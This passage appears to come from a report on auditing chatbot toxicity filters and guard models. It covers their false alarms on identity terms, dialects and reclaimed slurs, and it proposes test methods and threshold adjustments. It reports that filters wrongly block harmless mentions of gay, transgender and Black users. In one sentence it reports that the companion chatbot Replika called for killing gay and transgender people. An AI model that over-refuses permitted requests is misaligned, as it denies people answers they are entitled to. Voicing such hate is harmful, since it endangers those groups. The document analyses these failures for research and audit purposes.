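The published shares are rounded, so the results for the rarer terms are rough. The result for "gay" is well supported. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) counted 868 comments containing the word in the data that Dixon and colleagues released, and 57.4% of them were toxic.

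Dixon and colleagues point out that their classifiers could use context. But there were so few harmless examples that training didn't penalize the classifiers for ignoring it. Toxic comments also tended to be shorter than others, so short length was itself a sign of toxicity.

Jigsaw also ran Perspective API, a service that scored comments for toxicity and became the best-known filter of its kind. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the fault in toxicity classifiers generally: they rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared two versions of Perspective's model. The first gave high scores to harmless sentences containing "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian", and to a lesser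 extent "transgender" and "heterosexual". The later version, built after Jigsaw had worked on the problem, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The Wikipedia counts gave no reason to expect high scores for "heterosexual". People may use that word in the same arguments as "homosexual", and the model may have treated the two as similar.

*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) examined 405,130 comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. Of the comments that mentioned any identity, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest. The difference is smaller than for "gay" on Wikipedia, partly because the 14.9% figure covers all identities, including those that seldom attract abuse.

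Reichert and colleagues at Stanford then ran Perspective on 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity. It flagged 10.3% of them, including "When bias drives discipline, black girls miss out on the chance to learn" and a tweet in memory of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The researchers suspect that Perspective flagged such tweets for their grim subjects rather than for any hostility. But nobody checked that the tweets were harmless, and the study did not include tweets that mentioned no identity, so the 10.3% does not show how much more often Perspective flags tweets that do.

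Reichert and colleagues' own classifier flagged only 6.9%, but many of its errors differed from Perspective's. It flagged greetings for Ramadan and for Israel's independence day, which Perspective had passed. They attribute this to a shortage of training comments about religion and sexuality. A filter can therefore block harmless mentions of a group either because the group's name is common in abuse or because the training data contained too few examples of the name in any setting.

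Perspective itself will soon be history. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

Besides the skewed counts, the labels may be wrong, because the people who write them can misread a dialect or a word that a group uses about itself.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on African American English. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its probable dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found bias against the dialect in all five. A 2022 study found that annotators with more racist beliefs were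 more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Mislabelling is harder to detect than skewed counts. If annotators mark harmless tweets in a dialect as offensive, a classifier that reproduces their mistakes will score well on any test set they have labelled. Adding more comments labelled the same way will not fix this. Using language models as annotators may not fix it either. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated speakers of African American Vernacular English as more toxic.

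Annotators can also disagree about whether comments in standard English are toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared a pool of LGBTQ raters with a control pool. In the control pool, 80% marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, while no LGBTQ rater did. Every LGBTQ rater marked a comment that looked forward to women's suicides as toxic, but no control rater did. These extreme cases do not show how often the two pools disagreed, but a filter trained on the control pool's labels for these two comments would learn to block the first and allow the second.

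A reclaimed word is a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves, in friendship or pride. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) scored tweets by prominent American drag queens with a popular toxicity service, which rated a significant number of the accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Even members of the group a slur targets often disagree about how to label its reclaimed uses. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators about 300 posts that contained a slur against their own group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for a slur against gay men and 0.21 for the b-word. The 21 annotators came from networks of AI researchers, so they do not represent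 their communities, but they had more in common than a random sample would.

The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group and if the author did not. For the n-word and the anti-gay slur, Perspective's scores were closer to their answers about authors outside the group. A filter that receives only the text applies the same standard to every author, and for these two slurs that was roughly the standard the annotators applied to outsiders.

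Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran the same posts through four moderation systems and four general language models. Agreement with the annotators' majority view ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30 on a similar scale. It was worst for the n-word, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Some of this poor agreement must come from the labels, because when annotators barely agree with one another, the majority view of five or six people is an unreliable standard, and even a very good filter would seem to fail.

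### Guard models and the context they supply

A guard model works from a written policy, but the policy's wording does not always determine the model's decisions. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that a slur used affectionately within the group it targets does not meet that definition. Yet among the posts it flagged, Llama Guard 3 put reclaimed and hostile uses of slurs in largely the same categories, mainly hate.

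Asking a model why it flagged something is not much use. When Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, they got stock phrases about belittling or insulting people. Chance and Chang gave models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, and the models repeated the vocabulary of those definitions in their explanations, whichever label they assigned.

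The 2025 study tested general language models instructed to judge toxicity, much like GOV.UK Chat's guardrails, rather than dedicated guard models. In one test, GPT-4o gave yes-or-no verdicts on 30,000 news-site comments that human labellers had considered harmless. It flagged 49% of those with an insult, slur or swear word and 5.6% of those without. But comments without such words were far more common and so made up 1,589 of its 2,263 false alarms, which means a better word list could not have prevented most of the errors.

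Wang and colleagues suspected that models were supplying a hostile context for comments that had none, and looked for it in four steps:

1. They collected comments of fewer than ten words that a model had wrongly flagged, leaving out any with offensive terms.
2. They asked the same model who was most likely to have made each comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo imagined someone in a heated argument on an online forum.
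3. They used an embedder to measure how closely each topic, such as politics or the workplace, matched the imagined scenario and how closely it matched the original comment.
4. They repeated the process with harmless comments that the model had correctly passed.

For a topic t, the gap g is its similarity to the scenario minus its similarity to the comment. The index I(t) is, in effect, the share of comments with a positive gap minus the share with a negative one. The final measure is the difference between the two sets of comments:

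ΔI(t) = I(t) for flagged comments − I(t) for passed comments

If a topic appeared more strongly than in the comments in 70% of scenarios and less strongly in 30%, its index would be 0.4. If its index for passed comments were 0.1, ΔI would be 0.3, so the topic would be more typical of false alarms than of correct decisions.

Debate, conspiracy and politics had high contrast values in all three models tested, while race and gender had much lower ones. The value for Black people was near zero in every model, and the value for women was slightly raised in Llama-3.1 8B. The method therefore found little sign that these models inferred a racial context when they wrongly flagged a short comment. This result is weaker evidence about comments that name a group, because the group is already in the text and the model doesn't have to infer it.

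An imagined scenario may be a story that the model produces on request, with no influence on its verdict. To test for an effect, the researchers put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments and changed only the topic and speaker. These are the shares of comments that each model then flagged:

| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About something, someone commented | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
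| About workplace, a colleague commented | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| About politics, a politician commented | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| About politics, a Democrat commented | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| About politics, a Republican commented | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, attributing a comment to a Republican more than doubled the false alarms, from 49 to 107. With GPT-4 Turbo, it added only eight out of 5,000 comments. The attributions clearly changed some verdicts, but some of those changes may not be mistakes. The labellers judged each comment without an attribution, and a remark that is harmless when the speaker is unknown may be an insult in a political argument.

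The two parts of the study also gave inconsistent results. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the most even associations in the scenario test, yet its verdicts on politics shifted more than those of the other models. The scenarios may suggest which topics to test, but they poorly predict how much a topic affects a given model's decisions. None of the introductions mentioned race, gender, religion or sexuality. An auditor could test these with the same design by replacing "a Republican commented" with, for example, "a Muslim commented".

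### What users see when a filter fires

The effect of a toxicity label or score on people depends on how the builder uses it. Dixon and colleagues compare two websites that use the same biased classifier. One removes comments with high scores, which makes it harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". The other has moderators review high-scoring comments first, so harmless comments with the word may appear sooner than others. A chatbot usually has no moderator to correct the label or score before the user gets a reply.

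With a stock refusal, the user at least knows something went wrong and can try other words. The woman who asked about a birth certificate might write "my spouse" instead of "my wife". If that gets past the filter, the search lacks the detail it needs to find the rules for two mothers, so having to hide who she is may get her a worse answer. Some chatbots respond to a listed word with an automatic warning not to continue, according to Schlesinger and colleagues. A user who has only named their own group then gets a reprimand.

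If the chatbot changes the subject, as BlenderBot 3 did, it may respond to a user who says they have just come out to their parents by asking about the user's favourite film. The user may take this as a sign of stupidity or distaste.

Users are least likely to notice the blocking when the filter screens draft replies. The generator writes several candidate replies, the filter discards those that mention the group, and the system sends one of the others. A teenager who asks for novels about growing up gay might get a list of novels about growing up. An auditor who counts stock messages will miss this, so the stage log has to include the discarded drafts.

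A chatbot that ends the conversation after a flag turns a small difference per message into a large one. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 4% of messages that mention one group and 1% of other messages. If each message carries a separate risk, the chance of losing a ten-message conversation is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34% for the first group, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% for everyone else

The gap has grown from three percentage points to 24. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the risks are not independent: a filter that passes a word once will often pass it again. It would still be larger than the gap for a single message.

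### The people whom filters silence are also targets of abuse

The American LGBTQ advocacy organization GLAAD writes in *Build for Everyone* (2026) that AI systems often fail to distinguish hate speech from reclaimed language, community terms, humour or satire, and so suppress legitimate expression. Some users now alter their language to get past the filters, a practice known as "algospeak". Most of this evidence concerns social media, where a filter removes a post, but the same error in a chatbot denies the user an answer.

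The usual reply is that these groups need the filters most, a point GLAAD also makes. It wants companies to keep up with new slurs and organized harassment, and it cites a case in which the companion chatbot Replika called for killing gay and transgender people. A filter that ignored every text containing the word "gay" would raise no false alarms on those texts, but it would also let Replika's message through. In a 2025 LGBT Tech survey that GLAAD quotes, 71% of LGBTQ adults in the United States were concerned about AI bias in content moderation, and 65% hoped that better moderation tools would protect them.

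A stricter threshold makes a filter miss fewer hostile posts but block more harmless ones. Some filters, however, make both errors with the same group. Chance and Chang found that OpenAI's moderation model gave raised hate and harassment scores to many posts with reclaimed slurs. It also gave near-zero hate scores to many posts that annotators considered derogatory, especially those with the b-word. If a harmless post scores higher than a hostile one, no threshold can allow the harmless post and block the hostile one.

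## Testing a toxicity filter and adjusting it

An auditor who suspects a toxicity filter of bias tests it separately from the rest of the chatbot by sending texts directly to it and recording its scores and decisions. Real traffic works poorly for this because it contains few harmful messages and nobody has labelled them. The auditor can later use the same method to check what each adjustment to the filter makes worse.

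### Running the test

The test has five steps:

1. Collect harmless and harmful texts about each group, in similar numbers and on similar subjects.
2. Have people label them, including members of the group, before anyone runs the filter.
3. Run every text through the filter exactly as the chatbot would, with the same threshold, instructions and surrounding conversation.
4. Calculate the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for each group, with confidence intervals.
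5. Have people read the harmless texts that the filter flagged, and a sample of those it passed, to check the labels.

A language model can write texts for the first step. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one to write a text that broke a specific rule and then a harmless text on the same topic. For a government chatbot, the harmful text might be a demand that registrars turn lesbian couples away, and the harmless one might be a question about which documents a lesbian couple should bring. A filter that reacts only to the word "lesbian" will treat both texts the same way.

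The exact setup in the third step can greatly change the results. *Safety-Flag* gave models two lettered options, one for flagging a text and one for passing it. When the researchers swapped the letters, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark fell from 97% to 33%.

A filter's false-alarm rate and miss rate are each misleading without the other. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services on texts about eight groups, with half of the texts hateful. In one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people, so at least 185 of its flags were false alarms. An auditor who had tested only hateful texts would have thought the service excellent. Testing only non-hateful texts can also hide a problem. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3's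 disparity between groups was only 0.046 in false alarms but 0.51 in misses, where zero would mean equal rates.

The harmful texts should include hostility without slurs. In the same audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API missed 21% of the hateful texts in a set of news-site comments and 75% of those in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset in which much of the hate is implicit.

Hartmann and colleagues note that comparing groups in this way also assumes that the labels are right and that the texts about each group are equally difficult to classify. If one group's texts include more borderline cases, the filter will make more mistakes about that group even if the group's name has no effect. The researchers therefore also built 34 neutral matched pairs. Pairs like these, or the template sentences that revealed a classifier's reaction to "gay" in the HolisticBias study, avoid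 this problem, but neutral sentences can only test for false alarms.

The Wilson interval is a good choice for error rates close to zero. For a rate p measured on n texts, its 95% limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Suppose a filter flags 2 of 100 harmless texts about group A and 6 of 100 about group B. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.6% to 7.0% and 2.8% to 12.5%, so the groups' true rates could easily be equal. If the filter instead flags 20 of 1,000 texts about group A and 60 of 1,000 about group B, the intervals are 1.3% to 3.1% and 4.7% to 7.6%, and the gap is clear.

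### An audit of seven filters

The broadest recent comparison of how filters treat mentions of different groups dates from June 2026. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters, which developers use to remove text from web pages before training a language model on them, and three guard models. Two of the pretraining filters are word lists: HateBase contains slurs and Shutterstock contains sexual vocabulary. The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are classifiers. The researchers ran all seven on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared sentences that mentioned different genders and regions of origin. These are the shares that each system flagged:

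| | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard 3** | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| **MD-Judge** | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| **Qwen3Guard** | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| **Shutterstock** | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| **Dolma** | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| **HateBase** | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| **HateBERT** | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three guards also flagged more mentions of women than of men. For Llama Guard 3, the rates were 30.1% and 19.4%.

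These rates are far higher than a chatbot's users would see, because they come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four pretraining filters had already flagged. That selection may also explain part of the gap. More than three quarters of the transgender mentions contained a word from Shutterstock's sexual list, compared with fewer than half of the cisgender ones, so a guard that responded only to sexual vocabulary would still flag more of the transgender mentions.

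The results for Central America make this explanation more plausible. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned the region and 26.2% of those that mentioned other regions. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a word from the sexual list, so Llama Guard 3 may have flagged them because they were pornography or advertisements for sex. Some of the flags could still be wrong, since such lists also catch sex education and harmless mentions of body parts. Matched pairs would show how much of each gap came from the group's name.

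Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged and 88.5% of what the pretraining filters flagged. These figures aren't error rates for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which left few clear cases. The researchers also counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. The students agreed on 85% of the annotations, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. They were also judging what to remove from training data, and someone might keep a sentence about drugs in that data but not want a school's chatbot to repeat it.

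The students' reasons are a useful model for the last step of a filter test. The students would have kept 76 sentences for their practical information, including one, flagged by Dolma, about examining warts. They would have removed 41 sentences for presenting sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 others, including an advertisement for call girls, so that sex workers remained visible. The filter was wrong to flag the wart sentence. Whether flagging the others is a mistake depends on what the filter is supposed to block, which its builder has to decide before anyone can count the mistakes.

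### False alarms and misses in Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag*, from September 2026, measured both errors on the same texts. It combines seven safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The researchers gave the items to general language models with instructions to flag or pass each one, and to four dedicated guard models:

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | |
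| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| **Guard models** | | |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |

The guards' results exclude one of the seven benchmarks because it covers everyday morality, which is outside their purpose. On the other six, the general models averaged 32.9% false alarms and 18.2% misses. All four guards had lower false-alarm rates, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had much higher miss rates. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were texts it was not designed to catch. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks named after them.

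The general models in the table are small and fairly old. A newer one, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones.

The most relevant of the seven benchmarks is ToxiGen, which consists of statements about social groups. It includes the coming-out sentence that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrongly flagged. Mistral flagged 61% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, well above its average, which suggests that mentions of groups were a particular problem for it. Llama flagged 94%, but it also flagged every harmless item in the morality benchmark, so its problem was much broader. OLMo flagged only 1% but missed 72% of the harmful statements, including one that said disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. *Safety-Flag* does not break the results down by group, so it cannot show whether any model treated one group worse than another.

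Which filter is best depends on how common harmful messages are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* combines these in one formula:

R = (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate) + π × λ × (miss rate)

Here π is the share of messages that are harmful and λ is how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If λ is 10 and 1% of messages are harmful, R is 0.08 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.14 for WildGuard. If 10% are harmful, R is 0.39 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.23 for WildGuard, so WildGuard is the better choice. A builder should calculate R for each group separately, because the filter with the lowest overall R may have a high R for a small group.

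When harmful messages are rare, most flags will be mistakes even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 100 out of 10,000 messages are harmful, a filter with Llama Guard 3's error rates would flag about 66 harmful messages and 475 harmless ones.

### From one message to a whole conversation

Small false-alarm rates add up over a conversation. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages that mention group A and 6% of those that mention group B. By the same calculation as in the earlier example with rates of 1% and 4%, it would interrupt about 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations for group A and 46% for group B.

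To interrupt no more than 5% of such conversations, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per message.

Overall rates of 2% and 6% are realistic for current guards. *PGuard* (2026) tested five separate guard models on two sets of ordinary prompts. The guards flagged 0.2% to 0.6% of the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions, and 5% to 15% of those in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some of the WildChat flags may be correct, because real users do make harmful requests. The study did not compare groups, so it does not support the difference between A and B, which is invented.

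These figures again assume that messages are independent, which they rarely are. With a false-alarm rate of 6% per message, the share of interrupted conversations could be as low as 6%, if the filter flags every message in the affected conversations, or as high as 60%, if it never flags two in the same conversation. For group A, the range is 2% to 20%. The auditor should therefore also run whole conversations through the filter and count the interruptions.

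*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors that assess the risk of a conversation as a whole. One detector raised false alarms on 11.6% of about 1,000 presumably harmless chats when its threshold was chosen on one version of a benchmark, and on 20.0% when the threshold was chosen on a paraphrased version. Two other detectors raised none. The sample excluded chats containing known unsafe keywords, which may have removed many of the chats most likely to cause false alarms.

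### Changing the filter itself

A word list is the simplest filter to repair. The builder deletes the entry that causes the false alarms, or adds exceptions such as "Pakistan", and accepts that some variants of the slur will get through.

If the filter is a general language model with written instructions, like GOV.UK Chat's guardrails, the builder can reword them. This takes almost no effort, but the effect is hard to predict. In *Safety-Flag*, a paraphrase of the instructions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 68% to 45%, while its miss rate rose only from 21% to 24%. For Gemma-2-9B, swapping the answer letters lowered the false-alarm rate on the morality benchmark from 26% to 4% but raised the miss rate from 6% to 46%. The builder should therefore retest both error rates after any change in wording.

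The most direct way to repair a trained classifier or guard model is to balance its training data. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, 60 of the 100 that contained "gay" were abusive. Adding 500 harmless comments with the word would lower the abusive share to 10%, about the same as for all comments. A simple classifier would then treat the word as almost no evidence of abuse. As a result, it would also give lower scores to some hostile comments about gay people.

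The added comments need to resemble what users write. If they all come from an encyclopedia, the classifier may learn that encyclopedic prose is safe and still treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity in a chat message. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms that could appear in harmful requests and had a language model write harmful prompts about them. For the harmless prompts, they converted Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics into instructions a user might give. A builder could do the same with the names of social groups, but *ExpGuard* did not test this.

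Balancing also requires access to the training process, which customers of a commercial moderation service don't have.

### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers return a score, and the builder chooses the threshold above which the chatbot blocks a message. Raising it reduces false alarms and increases misses. These are invented results for the filter in the conversation example:

| Threshold | False alarms, group A | False alarms, group B | Misses, group A | Misses, group B |
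|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 4% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 2% | 35% | 32% |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would reduce the share of ten-turn conversations that are interrupted from 46% to 18% for group B and from 18% to 5% for group A, again assuming independent turns. The filter would also miss nearly twice as many harmful messages about each group. The gap in false-alarm rates would shrink from 4 percentage points to 1.5, but the ratio of group B's rate to group A's would rise from three to four.

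A badly chosen threshold can make a useful filter look poor. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API gave a hateful ToxiGen text a higher score than a harmless one about 83% of the time, but it classified only 62% of the texts correctly. It flagged just 1.2% of the harmless texts, so a lower threshold could have caught many more of the hateful ones with only a modest increase in harmless texts flagged.

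Separate thresholds for different types of harm can limit how much more harmful content gets through when a builder loosens a filter. *PGuard* supports these, and also has different thresholds for users' messages and chatbots' replies. If a filter wrongly flags mentions of same-sex couples as "sexual content", the builder can raise the threshold for that category without letting more requests about weapons through.

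Some filters have no adjustable threshold. A word list gives only a yes or no, and Kang and colleagues note that many commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, do not provide an explicit score. If the threshold is adjustable, the builder should choose it on one set of texts and measure the error rates on another, because the chosen threshold may suit the first set partly by luck.

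### Why temperature scaling changes no decisions

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence, and it is easy to mistake for a repair. Suppose a filter calculates a number z, the logarithm of the odds that a text is harmful, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Many models are overconfident, so texts that they call harmful with 99% confidence are harmful much less often than that. Temperature scaling divides z by a positive number T, chosen so that the probabilities match the actual frequencies as closely as possible on a set of labelled texts:

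p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The filter flags a text when the probability exceeds 50%, which happens when z is positive. Dividing by T doesn't change the sign of z, so the filter flags the same texts as before. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Safety-Flag* found a best T of about 9. If the model had given a harmless text a 99% probability of being harmful, this T would lower the probability to 62%, and the model would still flag the text. The texts also stay in the same order, because every z is divided by the same number.

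The builder has to convert any other threshold too. If T is 9, a threshold of 90% before scaling corresponds to about 56% afterwards. A builder who leaves it at 90% will see fewer flags, but only because this in effect raises the threshold.

Across the six general models in *Safety-Flag*, scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about a sixth to a third of its original size. This makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't help a group whose harmless messages the filter blocks.

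### Different thresholds for different groups

A builder can equalize false alarms by giving each group its own threshold. In the invented table, a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B produces a false-alarm rate of 2% for both. But the filter would then let through 32% of harmful messages about group B and 20% of those about group A. Thresholds alone usually can't equalize both error rates, because changing a group's threshold to lower one raises the other. Equalizing both requires a filter that separates harmful from harmless texts equally well for both groups.

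The filter also has to recognize which group a message is about. A list of group names would miss messages in a dialect that name no group, and it would not determine which threshold to use for a message about gay Muslims. People could also get abuse past the filter by adding the name of a group with a higher threshold. Separate thresholds are therefore better as a temporary measure while the builder retrains the filter.

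### Sending uncertain cases to people

A builder can have people review the filter's least confident decisions. In *Safety-Flag*, passing the least confident half of Gemma-2-9B's decisions to reviewers lowered the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes. Reviewing half of all messages would be too expensive for most chatbots. With a fifth reviewed, Gemma's error rate on the rest was 12.6%.

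Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, simpler model to predict when a language model's moderation decision would be wrong, and sent those cases to human reviewers. They set the cutoff by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of an undetected mistake, estimating the latter from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as a mistake. Because this calculation assigns every mistake the same cost, it can't be used to detect when most of the mistakes fall on one group.

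Their system also lets the language model mark a case as uncertain for one of two reasons. If evidence is missing, such as the context of a remark, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the policy does not cover the case, it goes to the people who maintain the policy. A reclaimed slur could belong in either category, depending on whether the policy covers reclaimed slurs.

Reviewing only uncertain cases can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, including one of online comments that they divided by whether each was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity. As the classifier abstained on more comments, its average accuracy on the rest improved. For the group on which it had been least accurate, accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. The classifiers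 made a disproportionate number of confident mistakes about such groups. For example, a filter that has learned to link "gay" with abuse might give "I am a gay man" a score of 0.95, and reviewers who see only messages with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 will never correct that mistake.

The opposite can also happen. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so their members may have to wait more often for a person to review their messages. Reviewers should therefore also get a random sample of confident flags for each group, to check whether the filter is confident for bad reasons.

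Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy in a training method called group DRO, which uses group labels to produce similar accuracy across groups. When classifiers trained this way abstained on uncertain cases, accuracy improved for every group. But the builder has to know which group each training text belongs to.

In a chatbot, the user is also waiting for a reply. The builder can transfer the conversation to a member of staff, if one is available, or have people review the cases later to improve the filter, which is too late for the original user. A second model is faster. *PGuard* can send everything it flags to a larger guard that reasons about the text before confirming or overturning the flag. This can remove false alarms but not misses, since the second guard only receives flagged text. It also helps less if the two guards make the same mistakes. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues,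 MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, so they often flagged the same sentences.

### Letting users set their own tolerance

A filter that uses only the text cannot determine whether the person using the chatbot welcomes a reclaimed word or finds it hurtful. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) let users decide. Their filter scored the short phrases in each chatbot reply with Perspective API and used the highest score for the whole reply. It showed replies scoring below 0.35 and blocked those scoring 0.7 or above. For replies between the two thresholds, it identified the phrase responsible and let users choose whether to see the reply. Those who chose to see it could then choose whether to filter similar replies in future.

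Thirty volunteers at Google DeepMind chatted about identity with two versions of a chatbot, one with this system and one with a single threshold of 0.35. The analysis covered the 27 who passed an attention check. They chose to see the reply every time the chatbot asked, and 68% of the time they also relaxed the filter for later messages. The filter interrupted conversations 2.4 times on average, compared with 4.8 under the single threshold. Usability ratings rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100 (95% confidence interval for the increase, 2.6 to 13.8 points).

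However, participants found it harder to modify the chatbot's responses with the new system than without it. Chien and colleagues suggest that being offered a choice may have led participants to expect more control than they got. Participants could unblock a reply but not change what it said.

The study gives little evidence about the people it was meant to help, because the volunteers came from internal groups interested in responsible AI and the researchers did not ask about their race, gender or sexuality. The researchers also set a strict lower threshold so that the filter would intervene often enough to study. A product with a higher threshold would interrupt users less often, so there would be fewer interruptions to remove. The filter still blocks a reclaimed slur that scores 0.7 or more, whatever the user wants. Raising that limit would help people who use such words about themselves,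 but it would also let anyone else choose to see more hostile replies.

The system applies only to the chatbot's replies. If an input filter blocks the user's own message, there is no reply to preview, so a builder would need to add a similar choice at that stage. The system also burdens users, who have to keep answering questions about words that the filter should have classified correctly, and people whose groups the filter misjudges most will get the most questions.

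## Testing the retrieval stage

If both messages in a matched pair pass the input filter and the replies still differ, the auditor next checks the documents the retriever returned. The auditor tests the retriever by sending queries straight to it, without a generator, and comparing the results.

### How the search picks its documents

The search compares the query's vector with vectors prepared in advance. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the builder splits the documents into short pieces, the embedder turns each piece into a vector, and a database stores the vectors. For each query, the system keeps the k pieces with the highest similarity scores. In many systems, a second model, the reranker, rescores a longer list of candidates before this selection. The chosen pieces then go into the generator's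 prompt, usually with the best match first.

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the document's vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Because the system discards everything after the first k pieces, a small difference in score can have a large effect. Suppose k is 5, and the fifth and sixth pieces score 0.71 and 0.70. If changing "husband" to "wife" lowers the fifth piece's score by 0.02, the generator never receives it.

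### Where a gap can enter

The collection may contain less about one group than another. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) built a collection of historical biographies, roughly three quarters of which were about men. When they searched it with questions such as who had an impact as a philosopher, the top result was about a man 90% of the time, so the search made the collection's imbalance worse. They also asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose between a man and a woman who both fitted the question. It chose the man 54% of the time without documents and 90% of the time with one retrieved biography.

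Retrieval can also reduce a bias. The same model strongly preferred liberal answers to political questions, but giving it a document from a balanced collection of political statements moved it towards the centre. Turning off search in BlenderBot 2.0 barely changed the tone of its replies, but few of the test messages needed a search.

In chatbots that recommend films or products, the records also reflect what earlier users chose. Moradi and Farnadi describe in *Tidying Up the Conversational Recommender Systems' Biases* how this favours already popular items and disadvantages people with less common tastes.

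The query can also be a source of bias, because it may leave out a detail the user gave, as the database call did for the person who wanted a female psychiatrist. Retrieval can also miss a name that is spelled differently. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) gives an example in which an embedding-based search failed to match "esteban gomez" with "estevao gomez". People whose names have several common spellings may have this problem more often than others.

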